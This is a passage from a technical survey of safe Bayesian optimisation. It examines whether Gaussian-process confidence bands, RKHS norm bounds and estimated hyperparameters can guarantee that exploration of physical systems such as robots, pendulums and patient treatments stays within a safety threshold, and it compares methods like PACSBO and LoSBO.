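Suppose a laboratory completes n independent runs without a violation. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Rates up to about 3/n therefore remain plausible after n runs without a violation. The approximation is good once n is about 30 or more, and the table uses the exact formula.

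| Runs without a violation | Highest violation rate still compatible with the record | Chance of this record if the true rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 96% |
| 10 | 26% | 66% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 29% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | under 0.001% |

It takes about 300 runs without a violation to support a 99% guarantee. The last column uses a violation rate of 4% per run, roughly the average for β = 2 in the SafeOpt simulations. At that rate, a laboratory would still have about a two-in-three chance of completing ten runs without a violation. Even on the worst simulated function, 71% of runs stayed safe.

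The guarantee covers all the measurements in a run together, so each run counts as one trial. The first quadrotor test, with its 30 experiments, is therefore one trial. Even if each experiment were counted as a separate trial, a violation rate of up to about 10% per experiment would still be possible. Counting them separately would also overstate the evidence, because all 30 experiments involved the same function and the algorithm chose each setting based on earlier results.

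Even a few violations can be strong evidence against a guarantee. If the true violation rate were 1%, ten runs would produce two or more violations only about 0.4% of the time. Violations are harder to count on hardware than in simulation because the experimenter sees only noisy readings. Fiedler and colleagues note that a safe setting close to the threshold can produce a reading below it and cause a false alarm. An unsafe setting can also appear safe. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a setting whose true value is 0.05 below the threshold gives a reading above it 31% of the time. Published records may also understate the violation rate if laboratories are less likely to write up runs that end in a crash.

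Combining runs without violations from many laboratories increases the number of runs, n, but puts an upper bound only on the average violation rate across their machines. In the simulations with B = 2.5, the average rate across functions was below 1%, but the rate for one function was 13%.

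## Can the data show that the model's assumptions are wrong?

A few runs without violations are weak evidence for a guarantee. The readings themselves can prove that the norm bound B is too small, but no number of readings can prove that it is large enough.

### A lower limit on the norm

Suppose that an algorithm has measured f without noise at x₁, …, xₜ and obtained the values y. Many functions pass through these values. The one with the smallest norm is s(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, the posterior mean for zero noise, and its squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y. To see that no other function has a smaller norm, take any f in the RKHS with the same values. The difference f − s is zero at every measured input, so by the reproducing property its inner product with each k(·, xᵢ) is zero. Its inner product with s is then zero too, and

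‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖² ≥ yᵀK⁻¹y.

For example, two inputs 0.46 length scales apart have correlation 0.9 under the squared exponential kernel. Suppose the values of f there are 1 and −1. The matrix K has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, so Ky = 0.1y and yᵀK⁻¹y = 2/0.1 = 20. The norm of f is therefore at least √20, or about 4.5, so a user who assumed B = 4 was wrong. If both values had been 1, the lower limit would have been only 1.03.

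Noise weakens this test. A function of norm 4 can differ by up to 1.79 between these two inputs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it raises a difference of 1.79 to 2 or more about 7% of the time. Noisy readings of 1 and −1 are therefore some evidence against B = 4, but not enough to reject it at the usual 5% level.

More noise-free readings can raise the lower limit on the norm but never reduce it. The bump of width 0.5 from earlier lies outside the RKHS of a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1. Readings at −1, 0 and 1 show that its norm is at least 1.45. Two more, at −0.5 and 0.5, raise the limit to 3.7, which rules out B = 2. As the readings become denser, the limit grows without bound. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, consider such growth easy to detect, but they assume that one can evaluate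 f safely and without noise. Any finite set of readings gives a finite limit, so it can't distinguish a function outside the RKHS from one with a very large norm.

### A dip between the readings

Now suppose that f(0) and f(1) are both 1, again without noise, and that the threshold h is 0. For a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, the smallest possible norm is 1.12, and the function with that norm has the value 1.10 at x = 0.5. Other functions through the same two points satisfy a sharper version of the noise-free error bound, which Wenzel and colleagues use,

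|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ σ(x) √(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²).

Here σ(0.5) is 0.17. If the user assumes B = 2, then f(0.5) is at least 0.81, and the midpoint looks safe.

A function with norm 1/σ(0.5) = 5.7 attains this bound. It is zero at both measured inputs and −1 at the midpoint, so adding any multiple of it to s, however large, leaves both readings unchanged.

| Value at x = 0.5 | Smallest norm that fits both readings |
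|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.81 | 2 |
| 0 | 6.4 |
| −1 | 12 |

Functions of any norm from 1.12 upwards therefore fit the data exactly. A sufficiently narrow dip is outside the RKHS but still leaves the readings unchanged. No calculation from the two readings can tell these functions apart.

With more data, a function needs a larger norm to dip between the readings, but the dip is still possible. With two further readings at −1 and 2, a dip of depth 1 at the midpoint needs a norm of at least 10 instead of 5.7. This rules out the dip only if we already know that the norm is below 10. A reading at the midpoint would reveal the dip, but another dip could lie in one of the two smaller gaps. The same problem arises with an assumed Lipschitz constant L. Two readings refute L if they differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. If they don't, the function may still be steeper than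 L somewhere between them.

Someone mapping chlorophyll can use a few readings to check the gaps, but a safe explorer can check only the gaps it has already certified as safe. If B is too small, the reading that reveals this may violate the safety constraint. For example, the function from the previous discussion of jumps is 1 up to x = 1.2 and −1 beyond. Noise-free readings at 0, 0.5 and 1 imply a norm of at least 1.25, which is consistent with B = 2. A reading at 1.5 would raise this lower bound to 9.1, but that input is unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues make the same objection to estimating L during a safe search, since the readings used for the estimate would already have to be safe.

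Methods that estimate B from data, such as those in *PACSBO* (2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), therefore have to assume something about f beyond what the readings show.

### Choosing the bound in advance

If the readings can't supply an upper bound on the RKHS norm, the user has to get one from prior knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues checked whether any of the known mathematical descriptions of the norm could turn an engineer's knowledge into a numerical bound. One description, valid for every kernel, gives the norm as the highest lower bound that any finite set of exact function values can produce, but any actual calculation uses finitely many values and so yields only another lower bound. The series and frequency formulas from earlier give the most weight to the fastest oscillations, but evaluating them requires knowing the whole function. Fiedler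 and colleagues know of no realistic, non-trivial case in which anyone has derived a numerical upper bound from prior knowledge.

A limit on how fast f can change is the kind of thing engineers do know, and it is not enough. Consider the ripples f(x) = cos(ωx) exp(−x²/8)/ω, whose slope never exceeds 1 for the three values of ω below. For a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, the frequency integral gives these norms:

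| ω | Height | Distance between crests | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 21 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 4,200 |

The lowest ripple has by far the largest norm. It would look like a minor wobble on a plot, and few people would guess that it needs a bound 3,000 times as large as the first ripple's.

The Matérn 1/2 kernel on an interval is an exception, because its norm depends only on the function's values and slopes. If the length scale is 1 and the interval has length 8, a function whose values and slopes stay between −1 and 1 has a norm of at most 3. For smoother kernels or more inputs, bounding the norm requires limits on higher derivatives, and a clinician would probably struggle to state a limit on the third derivative of a patient's response.

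Choosing a very large B to be safe doesn't work either, since B = 20 already stopped two thirds of the simulated SafeOpt runs from starting. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that researchers may have overlooked the problem because most other kernel methods don't use B. The theory of support vector machines, for instance, often requires only that the target function lie in a suitable RKHS.

### Bands that adapt to unknown smoothness

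Statisticians met a similar obstacle in the 1990s. They call a confidence band *honest* if, above some known sample size, it has the promised coverage for every function in a class. They call it *adaptive* if it is also about as narrow for each function as it could be if the user knew that function's smoothness.

Adapting to the function's smoothness can considerably reduce the amount of data needed. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the width of the best possible band takes about eight times as much data for functions with one bounded derivative, and about 5.7 times as much for functions with two. Ideally, a band would be valid for both kinds of function and shrink at the faster rate whenever the true function has two bounded derivatives.

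Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, proved that confidence intervals for a probability density cannot adapt to unknown smoothness, although restrictions on the density's shape can make this possible. Estimators, however, can adapt to unknown smoothness. Genovese and Wasserman (2008) remark that we may know our estimate is close to the true function yet be unable to demonstrate it.

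Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands*, explain the obstacle with a hidden-bump argument that allows for noise. They add one small, narrow bump to a flat density, at any of M places. The bump makes the density less smooth, but it is too small for any test to detect reliably among so many possible places. If an honest band were very narrow whenever the density is flat, one could test for a bump by checking whether any of the M bumpy densities fits inside the band. This test would be more reliable than any test can be, so an honest band must be wide enough to allow for the bumps even when the density is flat.

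Hoffmann and Nickl also show that an honest adaptive band for two degrees of smoothness exists exactly when one excludes the rough functions that are too close to the smooth ones for a test to tell them apart. The excluded zone shrinks as data accumulate, so every fixed function eventually leaves it. The resulting band has the right coverage for each function in the long run, but the sample size this requires depends on the unknown function, so someone with thirty readings can't know whether they are enough.

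Their result on an unknown bound is the closest to the problem of choosing B. For densities with less than one full derivative, the worst-case width of an honest band grows at least as fast as a power of the bound on the density's roughness. They add that one cannot reliably estimate this bound from the data without further assumptions.

These theorems concern independent draws from a density on an interval. They measure roughness by a Hölder norm rather than an RKHS norm; the Hölder norm limits a function's values and derivatives. *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) extends the result on excluded functions to noisy measurements at inputs fixed in advance.

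Another way to restore adaptation is to assume that the features of a function we can estimate from the data limit the size of those we can't. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (Bull, 2011) splits a function into components at finer and finer scales, numbered j. The function is self-similar if, in every block of scales from j to ρj, some component reaches at least a fraction ε of the function's overall roughness bound. The coarse components can then be used to limit the size of the fine ones hidden by noise. For such functions, Bull constructs an honest band that shrinks at the best possible rate without knowing the roughness bound. The condition is nearly necessary, because if the blocks may become longer and longer relative to j, no adaptive band exists, even if the bound is known.

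Bull shows that almost every function whose components are drawn at random from a natural distribution is self-similar for some ε and ρ. But the user has to choose ε and ρ before seeing how the function behaves, and Bull suggests relying on subject knowledge or on convention, as with the 95% confidence level. A response that is smooth except for one narrow, deep dip can fail to be self-similar for the chosen values, and clinicians most need to allow for this kind of function. Bull's results cover an idealised continuous, noisy record of the function, density estimation, and measurements at evenly spaced inputs.

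### How often do posterior intervals contain the truth?

Many users assume that the 95% interval from a Gaussian process posterior contains the true function value 95% of the time. For a fixed function, the actual coverage depends on whether the prior is smoother or rougher than the function.

*Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (Gugushvili, van der Vaart and Yan, 2018) studies functions that can be measured only indirectly, such as an initial temperature profile inferred from later temperatures. It assumes normal noise and a regular grid of inputs. If the prior is too smooth, coverage falls to zero as the number of measurements grows, because the posterior spread shrinks faster than the error caused by smoothing. The earlier length-scale example, in which coverage fell from 74% to 26%, shows the same effect on a small scale. A prior that is too rough gives very cautious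 sets.

Moderate caution need not make intervals much wider. Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati (2017), in *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression*, analyse priors that smooth slightly less than would be best for estimation, which statisticians call undersmoothing. With one input spread uniformly over an interval, the limiting coverage of nominal 95% intervals is 97.6% if the prior's smoothness is 2 and 96.9% if it is 3. The intervals still shrink at the best possible rate, and similar results hold for bands that cover all inputs at once. The theorem requires random, independent inputs, a known noise variance and a prior that smooths little enough for the true function, so the user again has to know how smooth that function is.

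Users often choose the length scale by maximum likelihood. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, study this procedure for a slightly simplified squared exponential kernel and a continuous noisy record of the function. Their credible set is a ball around the posterior mean that contains 95% of the posterior probability, with distance measured as a root-mean-square over the domain. For every function whose components all shrink at the same power rate, a strict form of self-similarity, the ball's coverage tends to zero as the amount of data, n, grows. Enlarging the ball doesn't help unless the enlargement factor grows at least as fast as √log n.

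Valid sets are possible for these functions, as one might expect from their self-similarity. Maximum likelihood gives too smooth a model, and Hadji and Szábo prove that coverage is restored by multiplying the fitted scaling parameter, which works like an inverse length scale, by log n and enlarging the ball by a large enough constant. Enlarging the original ball by a multiple of log n also works, for a broader class of functions. For analytic functions, which are much smoother, a constant enlargement is enough without either log n correction.

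They then simulated ordinary regression with random inputs and repeated each experiment 100 times. With 1,000 readings, the nominal 95% intervals at three inputs had the following coverage.

| Method | x = 0.25 | Peak, x = 0.32 | x = 0.75 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Scaling parameter × log n | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |
| Interval width × log n | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |

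At the function's peak, the standard interval missed the true value in 99 of 100 experiments with 100 readings and in all 100 with more readings, so more data did not help. Too much smoothing cuts off peaks and fills in troughs, and for a safety function the troughs are what matters. With the corrected scaling parameter, the interval still missed the true value at the peak half the time, because the theorem concerns the average error over the domain, not the error at the worst point. A Matérn kernel did better in the plots but was left out of the repeated experiments because the computation took too long.

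### When the algorithm chooses the inputs

None of these coverage theorems allows the algorithm to choose inputs in response to earlier readings. *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits* (Liu, 2023) does allow this, but it studies regret. It shows that no algorithm can achieve the best possible cumulative regret in two RKHSs of different smoothness at once. This limit on optimisation does not directly determine how often a band contains f.

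For bands, a counting argument extends the hidden dip to any measurement rule, with or without noise. Suppose that a user wants 95% coverage for a smooth function and for each of 300 functions that differ from it by a dip at one of 300 separate places. An algorithm with 30 readings can visit at most 30 of these places, so when it runs on the smooth function, some place has at most a 10% chance of being visited. If the dip is there, at least 90% of runs produce exactly the same data as without it. The band must contain the function with the dip in 95% of runs on that function, so it must also be wide enough to include the dip in at least 85% of runs on the smooth one. The user can exclude the dip only by assumption, for instance with a norm bound.

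The positive results are harder to transfer. Yang and colleagues rely on independent inputs, but an adaptive algorithm's inputs depend on the noise in earlier readings. Hu and Simchi-Levi used this dependence to construct their counterexample to narrow adaptive bands. Self-similarity poses a further problem for safe exploration. Bull's condition compares scales over the whole domain and does not require the function to be equally rough everywhere, so a patient's response can satisfy it even if all the sharp changes lie at currents beyond the safe range, where the algorithm never measures.

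## Can the smoothness assumptions be estimated from data without losing the guarantee?

The data give a lower bound on the norm of f but no upper bound, so a method that estimates the norm or the length scale from data has to add an assumption. Methods differ in what they assume and in whether the guarantee holds from the first measurement, which is needed when treating a patient, or only in the long run, which is enough for optimisation.

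### Fitting the length scale

Most users choose the hyperparameters by maximum likelihood. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, explain why this can make the band too narrow. With few data, short and long length scales often fit the readings about equally well, so the true length scale may be much shorter than the fitted one.

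Suppose the readings at x = 0 and x = 1 are both 1, with s² = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The likelihood keeps rising as ℓ increases, because a constant function fits two equal readings best. If the software searches only up to ℓ = 4, it returns 4. With h = 0 and β = 2, the lower edge of the band at x = 3 is then 0.13, so that point is certified as safe even though it is two units beyond the last reading. But the likelihood at ℓ = 4 is only 3.2 times the likelihood at ℓ = 1, and with ℓ = 1 the lower edge at x = 3 is −1.9. Safe exploration tends to produce data like this, since the first readings all come from a small area around the seed.

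Optimisers have the same problem. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, plot a function with a narrow peak at x = 0.3 that five readings have missed. The fitted length scale is so long that the optimiser keeps measuring at x = 1 and never finds the peak. Bull proved in 2011 that a standard optimiser with fitted hyperparameters may never find the optimum. Fitting only the signal variance is less dangerous. For noise-free data and Matérn-type kernels, Karvonen and co-workers showed in 2020 that the model then becomes overconfident slowly at worst, even if the kernel has the wrong smoothness.

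More data would help if the inputs were spread evenly, but an optimiser concentrates them where its model predicts high values. *Beyond Lengthscales* (2024), which proposes an optimiser that handles unknown hyperparameters of any type, notes that hyperparameter estimates from inputs chosen this way are not guaranteed to be correct.

### Shrinking the length scale during the search

*No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) avoids estimation. Its algorithm, A-GP-UCB, starts with a long length scale and shortens it on a fixed schedule while raising the norm bound. Both changes enlarge the set of functions that the model allows. For squared exponential and Matérn kernels in d dimensions, a function with norm B at length scale ℓ has a norm of at most B(ℓ/ℓ′)^(d/2) at any shorter length scale ℓ′. So once the model includes f, it keeps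 including f, provided that the norm bound grows at least this fast.

The average regret per measurement is guaranteed to go to zero, because an early period with a wrong model hardly affects the average over a long run. The new assumption is that f belongs to the RKHS for some length scale, however short, which the user doesn't need to know.

The guarantee doesn't limit how long the model can take to include f, so the method can't be used for safe exploration. Suppose the length scale starts at 1 and shrinks as t^(−0.1). The earlier bump of width 0.5 enters the RKHS when ℓ falls below 0.707, which takes 32 measurements. A bump half as wide takes 32,768. Until then the band has no guarantee, and the smoothness assumption is most optimistic at the start, when the length scale is longest. If the length scale keeps shrinking forever, σ eventually returns to its prior value everywhere except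 very close to the data, and a safe explorer can certify almost nothing.

Shrinking the length scale endlessly also slows an optimiser down, because the information gain grows in proportion to 1/ℓ^d. Ziomek and colleagues' algorithm, LB-GP-UCB, therefore keeps the longer length scales in use while gradually adding shorter candidates, each e^(1/d) times shorter than the last. Each candidate has a regret bound that should hold if its model is right. In each round the algorithm uses the candidate with the lowest current bound, and it drops any candidate that does worse, compared with the others, than its bound allows.

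The regret bound of A-GP-UCB is larger than that of an optimiser with the best length scale by some factor g. For LB-GP-UCB the factor is only log g, which is about 4.6 when g is 100. On a standard test function, maximum likelihood gave length scales that were too long, A-GP-UCB used ones that were too short, and LB-GP-UCB used ones close to the estimated best value.

### A band for a whole range of length scales

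Capone and colleagues want a band that is valid from the start. They put a prior distribution, called a hyperprior, on the length scale itself. The method has four steps:

1. Combine the hyperprior with the likelihood of the readings to get a posterior distribution for the length scale.
2. Find a short interval from ℓ′ to ℓ″ that contains the length scale with posterior probability 1 − δ.
3. Compute the posterior mean μ with any length scale in that interval, such as the maximum likelihood value.
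4. Compute σ with the shortest length scale, ℓ′, and widen the band by an enlarged multiplier.

With several inputs, each has its own length scale and its own interval. If β would be a valid multiplier for a known length scale, the enlarged one for a single input is

√(ℓ″/ℓ′) · (β + 2‖y‖/σₙ),

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared readings. The square root of ℓ″/ℓ′ accounts for the difference in σ between length scales, and the term with ‖y‖ accounts for the difference in μ. If the original band fails with probability ρ, the new one contains f everywhere with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

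In the example with two readings of 1, suppose the hyperprior on the length scale is uniform from 0.25 to 4. The 95% interval for the length scale then runs from about 0.8 to 4. At x = 3, σ rises from 0.35 with the fitted length scale to almost 1 with ℓ′. With β = 2, the lower edge of the band falls from 0.13 to about −1.2, so the point is no longer certified. The theorem, however, requires a multiplier of nearly 70 instead of 2, which would make the band too wide to be useful.

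Capone and colleagues accept that the theoretical multiplier is too large, and use 1.41 instead for all three methods in their experiments. The experiments therefore test the effect of the shorter length scale but not the theorem. The table gives the share of test values that fell outside the band. With this multiplier, about 16% of function values would fall outside the band if the model were correct.

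| Data | Training points | Maximum likelihood | Averaging over hyperparameters | Shortest length scale in the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 13 inputs | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| House prices, 13 inputs | 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Atmospheric CO₂, 1 input | 50 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine quality, 11 inputs | 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Robot arm, 21 inputs | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Robot arm, 21 inputs | 10,000 | 97% | not tested | 1% |

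The method had the lowest or joint lowest rate on every data set, and its rate was far lower than the others' on the robot arm. All three methods got worse with more data on the house prices, possibly in part because the comparison used noisy test values, and more data shrinks σ but not the noise.

The guarantee assumes that f is a draw from a Gaussian process whose length scale is itself drawn from the hyperprior. A uniform hyperprior from 0.25 to 4 rules out length scales below 0.25, and within that range the method still relies on the readings to determine which values are plausible. Capone and colleagues see no equivalent guarantee for a fixed function with bounded norm, because the frequentist theory does not allow for a distribution over hyperparameters.

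### Priors learned from related tasks

A laboratory that has already tuned similar machines can estimate the prior from that data instead of guessing it. In *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior*, Wang, Kim and Kaelbling (2018) estimate the mean and kernel from earlier tasks and prove that an optimiser using the estimated prior can have near-zero regret. They assume that the earlier functions and the new one are all drawn from the same Gaussian process.

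Rothfuss and colleagues adapt the idea to safety by searching for the hyperparameters that give the narrowest confidence bands that still contain the data from the earlier tasks. They tested the learned priors on benchmark functions and on a high-precision positioning machine. With these priors, safe optimisers found good settings faster and remained safe.

If a user knew the norm of f for each of 44 earlier machines, they could set B to the highest one. If the new machine is an independent draw from the same population, this gives 99% confidence that its norm exceeds B with probability at most 10%, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. Few clinics have detailed response functions for 44 similar patients, and even then, finite data would give only lower limits on the norms. A computer, however, can generate thousands of functions whose norms are known exactly.

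### Estimating the norm from random functions

Abdullah Tokmak and colleagues at Aalto University use such artificial functions to estimate B. Their first algorithm, *PACSBO*, begins with a neural network trained on SafeOpt runs with artificial functions. The network predicts the norm of f from the norm of the posterior mean and a measure of how densely the measurements cover the domain.

PACSBO then generates random functions that agree with the readings, apart from simulated noise. It accepts the prediction if the prediction is at least the average norm of these functions plus an allowance for sampling error. Otherwise it generates more functions, up to a limit, and finally multiplies the prediction by a safety factor chosen by the user. In an example where the true norm was 1, the smallest acceptable value of B was 5.71 after five readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

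By the theorem, an accepted B is at least the norm of f with probability 1 − δ, provided that the norm of f is no higher than the true average over the random functions. The proof deals only with the error from generating finitely many functions. The user still has to assume the difficult part, that f is no rougher than the average random function. There was also no proof yet that the measurements would be safe.

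The successor in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* takes a high norm from the sample instead of the average. In each round it does the following:

1. It generates m random functions, each a weighted sum of kernels. Some kernels have their centres at the measured inputs, with weights that make the function fit the readings up to simulated noise. The others have random centres and random weights between −a and a.
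2. It computes the norm of each function, sorts the norms and discards the r highest.
3. It sets B to the highest remaining norm, or to a neural network's prediction if that is higher.
4. If the previous round's B was lower, it keeps that value.

The number r comes from the scenario approach, a method for drawing conclusions about an unseen case from a random sample of cases. Let p be the acceptable probability that the norm of f exceeds B, and let q be the level that a random norm exceeds with probability p. B is below q only if at most r of the m norms exceed q. The method chooses the largest r for which this is sufficiently unlikely,

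Σ (m choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(m−i) ≤ κ, summed from i = 0 to r.

The experiments used m = 1,000, p = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, which allows r to be about 78.

The confidence band is Abbasi-Yadkori's, with the estimated B in place of a known one. The same estimate also replaces the Lipschitz constant L, through the kernel distance used in GoOSE. The theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − κ over the sample of random functions, that all measurements are safe with probability at least (1 − p)(1 − δ). With p = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

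The key assumption is that, after any set of readings, the norm of f is an independent draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. If this holds, the argument for a single round is correct.

The extension to all rounds is doubtful even under this assumption. Because the method keeps the lowest B so far, an estimate that is too low in any round makes the final one too low. The proof applies the 10% limit to the round in which the first failure occurs, but the limit holds only for a round fixed in advance, and the round of the first failure depends on chance. Dividing p and κ equally among 30 rounds would repair the argument, but each round would then need about 2,400 random functions, with none discarded, and B would be higher.

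### How the norm estimates performed

To test the estimates, Tokmak and co-workers generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10 and measured them at random inputs. The estimated B was too low for two of them. That 1% failure rate is well below the permitted 10%, and so few failures would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 3%. But the 200 functions were also weighted sums of kernels with random centres, so the test is weak evidence about functions of another kind.

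On one function of norm 5, SafeOpt with B = 1 took unsafe measurements, and with B = 25 it was too cautious to find the maximum in the available time. The new method found the maximum without an unsafe measurement. It was also safe on six simulated control problems with one to eight parameters, including a lunar lander in a wind that was absent from its controller's training. SafeOpt with a small B often violated the constraints on these problems.

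Part of the improvement on the larger problems came from placing small cubes around each measured input and estimating a separate norm inside each cube. The method can then explore faster where f is smooth, even if f changes sharply in a distant unsafe region. It can also use a fine grid inside each cube, whereas SafeOpt had to cover the whole domain with a coarse one. But every cube adds another estimate that can be too low, and the theorem applies to each cube separately.

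The hardware test used a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. The algorithm tuned two controller gains in 30 experiments, all of them safe, and improved the controller considerably. PACSBO had earlier completed 15 measurements on such a pendulum without a failure. Each test counts as only one run, so the two provide little evidence about the violation rate.

Tokmak and co-workers also ran the newer method with kernels other than the one that generated the function. It still explored safely, although the theorem no longer applied. This is encouraging, but they tested only one function with one input, and a handful of runs could easily miss a violation rate like the one Fiedler and colleagues found with a wrong length scale.

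### What the random functions assume

It may seem that the method learns the roughness of f from the readings. It does so only in part. Ignore the noise, and let s be the function of smallest norm through the readings. Each random function ρ also passes through them, so by the earlier argument

‖ρ‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖ρ − s‖².

The term ‖s‖² is the usual lower bound on the squared norm, and it depends on the readings. The remainder ρ − s is zero at every measured input and depends on the measurement locations and the random weights, but not on the measured values. If the kernel has signal variance 1, the average of ‖ρ − s‖² is the product of a²/3, the number of randomly placed kernels, and the average of σ² over the domain. B therefore falls as the measurements fill the domain, in the same way whether f is smooth or rough between them.

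The choice of a can decide whether a point counts as safe. Take the earlier example of a dip between noise-free readings of 1 at x = 0 and x = 1, with a squared exponential kernel and ℓ = 1. Suppose that the domain is the interval between the two readings and that each random function has 500 kernels. Without the neural network, the method gives approximately these results:

| Largest random weight a | Estimated B | Guaranteed value at x = 0.5 |
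|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 8.6 | −0.40 |

With h = 0, the midpoint counts as safe for a = 1 and a = 2 but not for a = 3. The two readings are the same in all three cases, so they cannot be used to choose between the values of a. A function that dips to zero at the midpoint has a norm of 6.4, which is more than the estimates for a = 1 and a = 2 allow.

One of PACSBO's own tests shows the same dependence. With a = 0.04 and 100 kernels, a random function typically has a norm of about 0.2 before any readings are taken, while the function being searched had a norm of 2. The search was still safe because of the neural network, but the network's predictions have no guarantee.

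Tokmak and co-workers acknowledge that their assumption imposes a prior on f and that they are essentially in the Bayesian setting. They argue that a fixed norm bound also requires prior knowledge, and that they at least combine their prior knowledge with data. Both points are fair, but with a correct norm bound the guarantee holds for every function whose norm is within the bound, whereas the 89% is partly an average over functions that f might have been.

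The new assumption is easier to assess than a bare value of B. No clinician knows the largest weight in a sum of 500 kernels, but a clinician can look at a plot of thirty random functions and judge whether real responses look like them. The plot can still mislead, because the ripples discussed earlier had tiny amplitudes but enormous norms.

### Random noise and random functions

The scenario approach can also replace assumptions about the noise. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, assume that a computer can generate errors with the same distribution as the real ones. In each round they generate a sample of errors and use the largest absolute value as a bound on the real error. These bounds replace the sub-Gaussian constant R in the band. The noise may have heavy tails and may vary with the input, but the method again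 requires the norm of f to be known, and they set it to 1 in their tests.

The drawback is that the multiplier can grow like √t, because the method adds up the squared bounds as if every error were close to its maximum. In a simulation with heavy-tailed noise, a standard safe optimiser took unsafe measurements and the new one did not, but this is weak evidence about the effect of heavy tails. The standard method used R = 0.00001, while the noise in the middle of the domain had a scale of 0.1, so even normal noise of that size would have invalidated its band. The new method also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 rounds without a violation.

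*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) does not use the norm. The user describes f as a sum of chosen basis functions with random weights. The program generates many such functions, adjusts each to fit the readings up to simulated noise, and uses their highest and lowest values at each input as the band. If f is an independent draw from the same distribution as the adjusted functions, the scenario approach gives the number of functions needed for the band to contain f everywhere with a chosen probability.

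For a grid of 1,000 points, a 90% band and 99.9% confidence, the classical formula requires 21,338 functions. In one example, only 41 of them touched the edge of the band. A newer version of the theory uses this count, and it needed a final sample of 674 functions and 1,877 in total. The resulting band was also narrower over most of the domain.

The basis functions don't have to be smooth. With Haar wavelets, which are step functions, and heavy-tailed weights, the band contained a discontinuous function that no norm bound for a continuous kernel could cover. This works because the user built jumps into the model. A user who chose smooth basis functions for the same problem would get a smooth band, with no warning that the true function has jumps.

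The safety theorem is weaker than the 2025 one because it covers each round separately. At the 90% level used in the experiments, 20 independent rounds that only just met the guarantee would have a 12% chance of all being safe. In a new pendulum test with two constraints, all 20 rounds were safe.

The prior is now explicit, and users can replace it with any distribution they can sample by computer. But it has to describe f correctly after every new reading, not just at the start. Tokmak and colleagues point out that their adjusted functions generally do not follow the Bayesian posterior. Even a function drawn from the user's initial distribution may therefore fail to satisfy the assumption after new readings. The researchers leave the effect of a wrong model to future work.

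## Which guarantees do not rest on the Gaussian-process assumptions?

Some methods use the Gaussian process only to choose measurements, or as a working model that may be wrong. Their guarantees depend on a bound on the slope of f, a count of past violations, or a correct description of the noise. Methods that estimate the norm or generate random functions still assume that f resembles something the user can describe in advance.

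### A slope limit instead of a norm bound

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, changes one step of SafeOpt. SafeOpt certifies a new input from the lower end of a confidence interval, whereas LoSBO certifies it from a single reading. The user supplies a Lipschitz constant L and a noise bound E, the largest size a measurement error can have. After a reading y at x, LoSBO certifies every x′ with

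y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The Gaussian process still determines which certified input to measure next, but it has no influence on which inputs count as certified.

Fiedler and colleagues prove by induction that every measurement is safe. The seeds are safe by assumption. If a measurement at x returns y, with error at most E, then f(x) ≥ y − E. The Lipschitz condition then gives f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′). The algorithm measures x′ only if this last bound is at least h, so f(x′) ≥ h.

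This argument does not use probability. If L and E are correct, every run is safe, whatever the kernel, the length scale or the norm of f. The user can refit the hyperparameters or change β during the search without losing the guarantee. L = 1 covers all three ripples from earlier, despite their very different norms. The bump of width 0.5, which no norm bound could cover, has a steepest slope of 1.21, so L = 1.21 covers it.

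The cosine function from the SafeOpt example, with h = 0, L = 1.1 and inputs 0.5 apart, also works as an example for LoSBO, here with E = 0.2. A reading of 1.5 at x = 0 means that f(0) is at least 1.3, so LoSBO certifies inputs up to 1.3/1.1 = 1.18 away, which are x = 0.5 and x = 1. A reading of 1.1 at x = 1 then certifies x = 1.5. A reading of 0.7 at x = 1.5 does not certify x = 2, because 0.7 − 0.2 − 1.1 × 0.5 = −0.05, which is below h.

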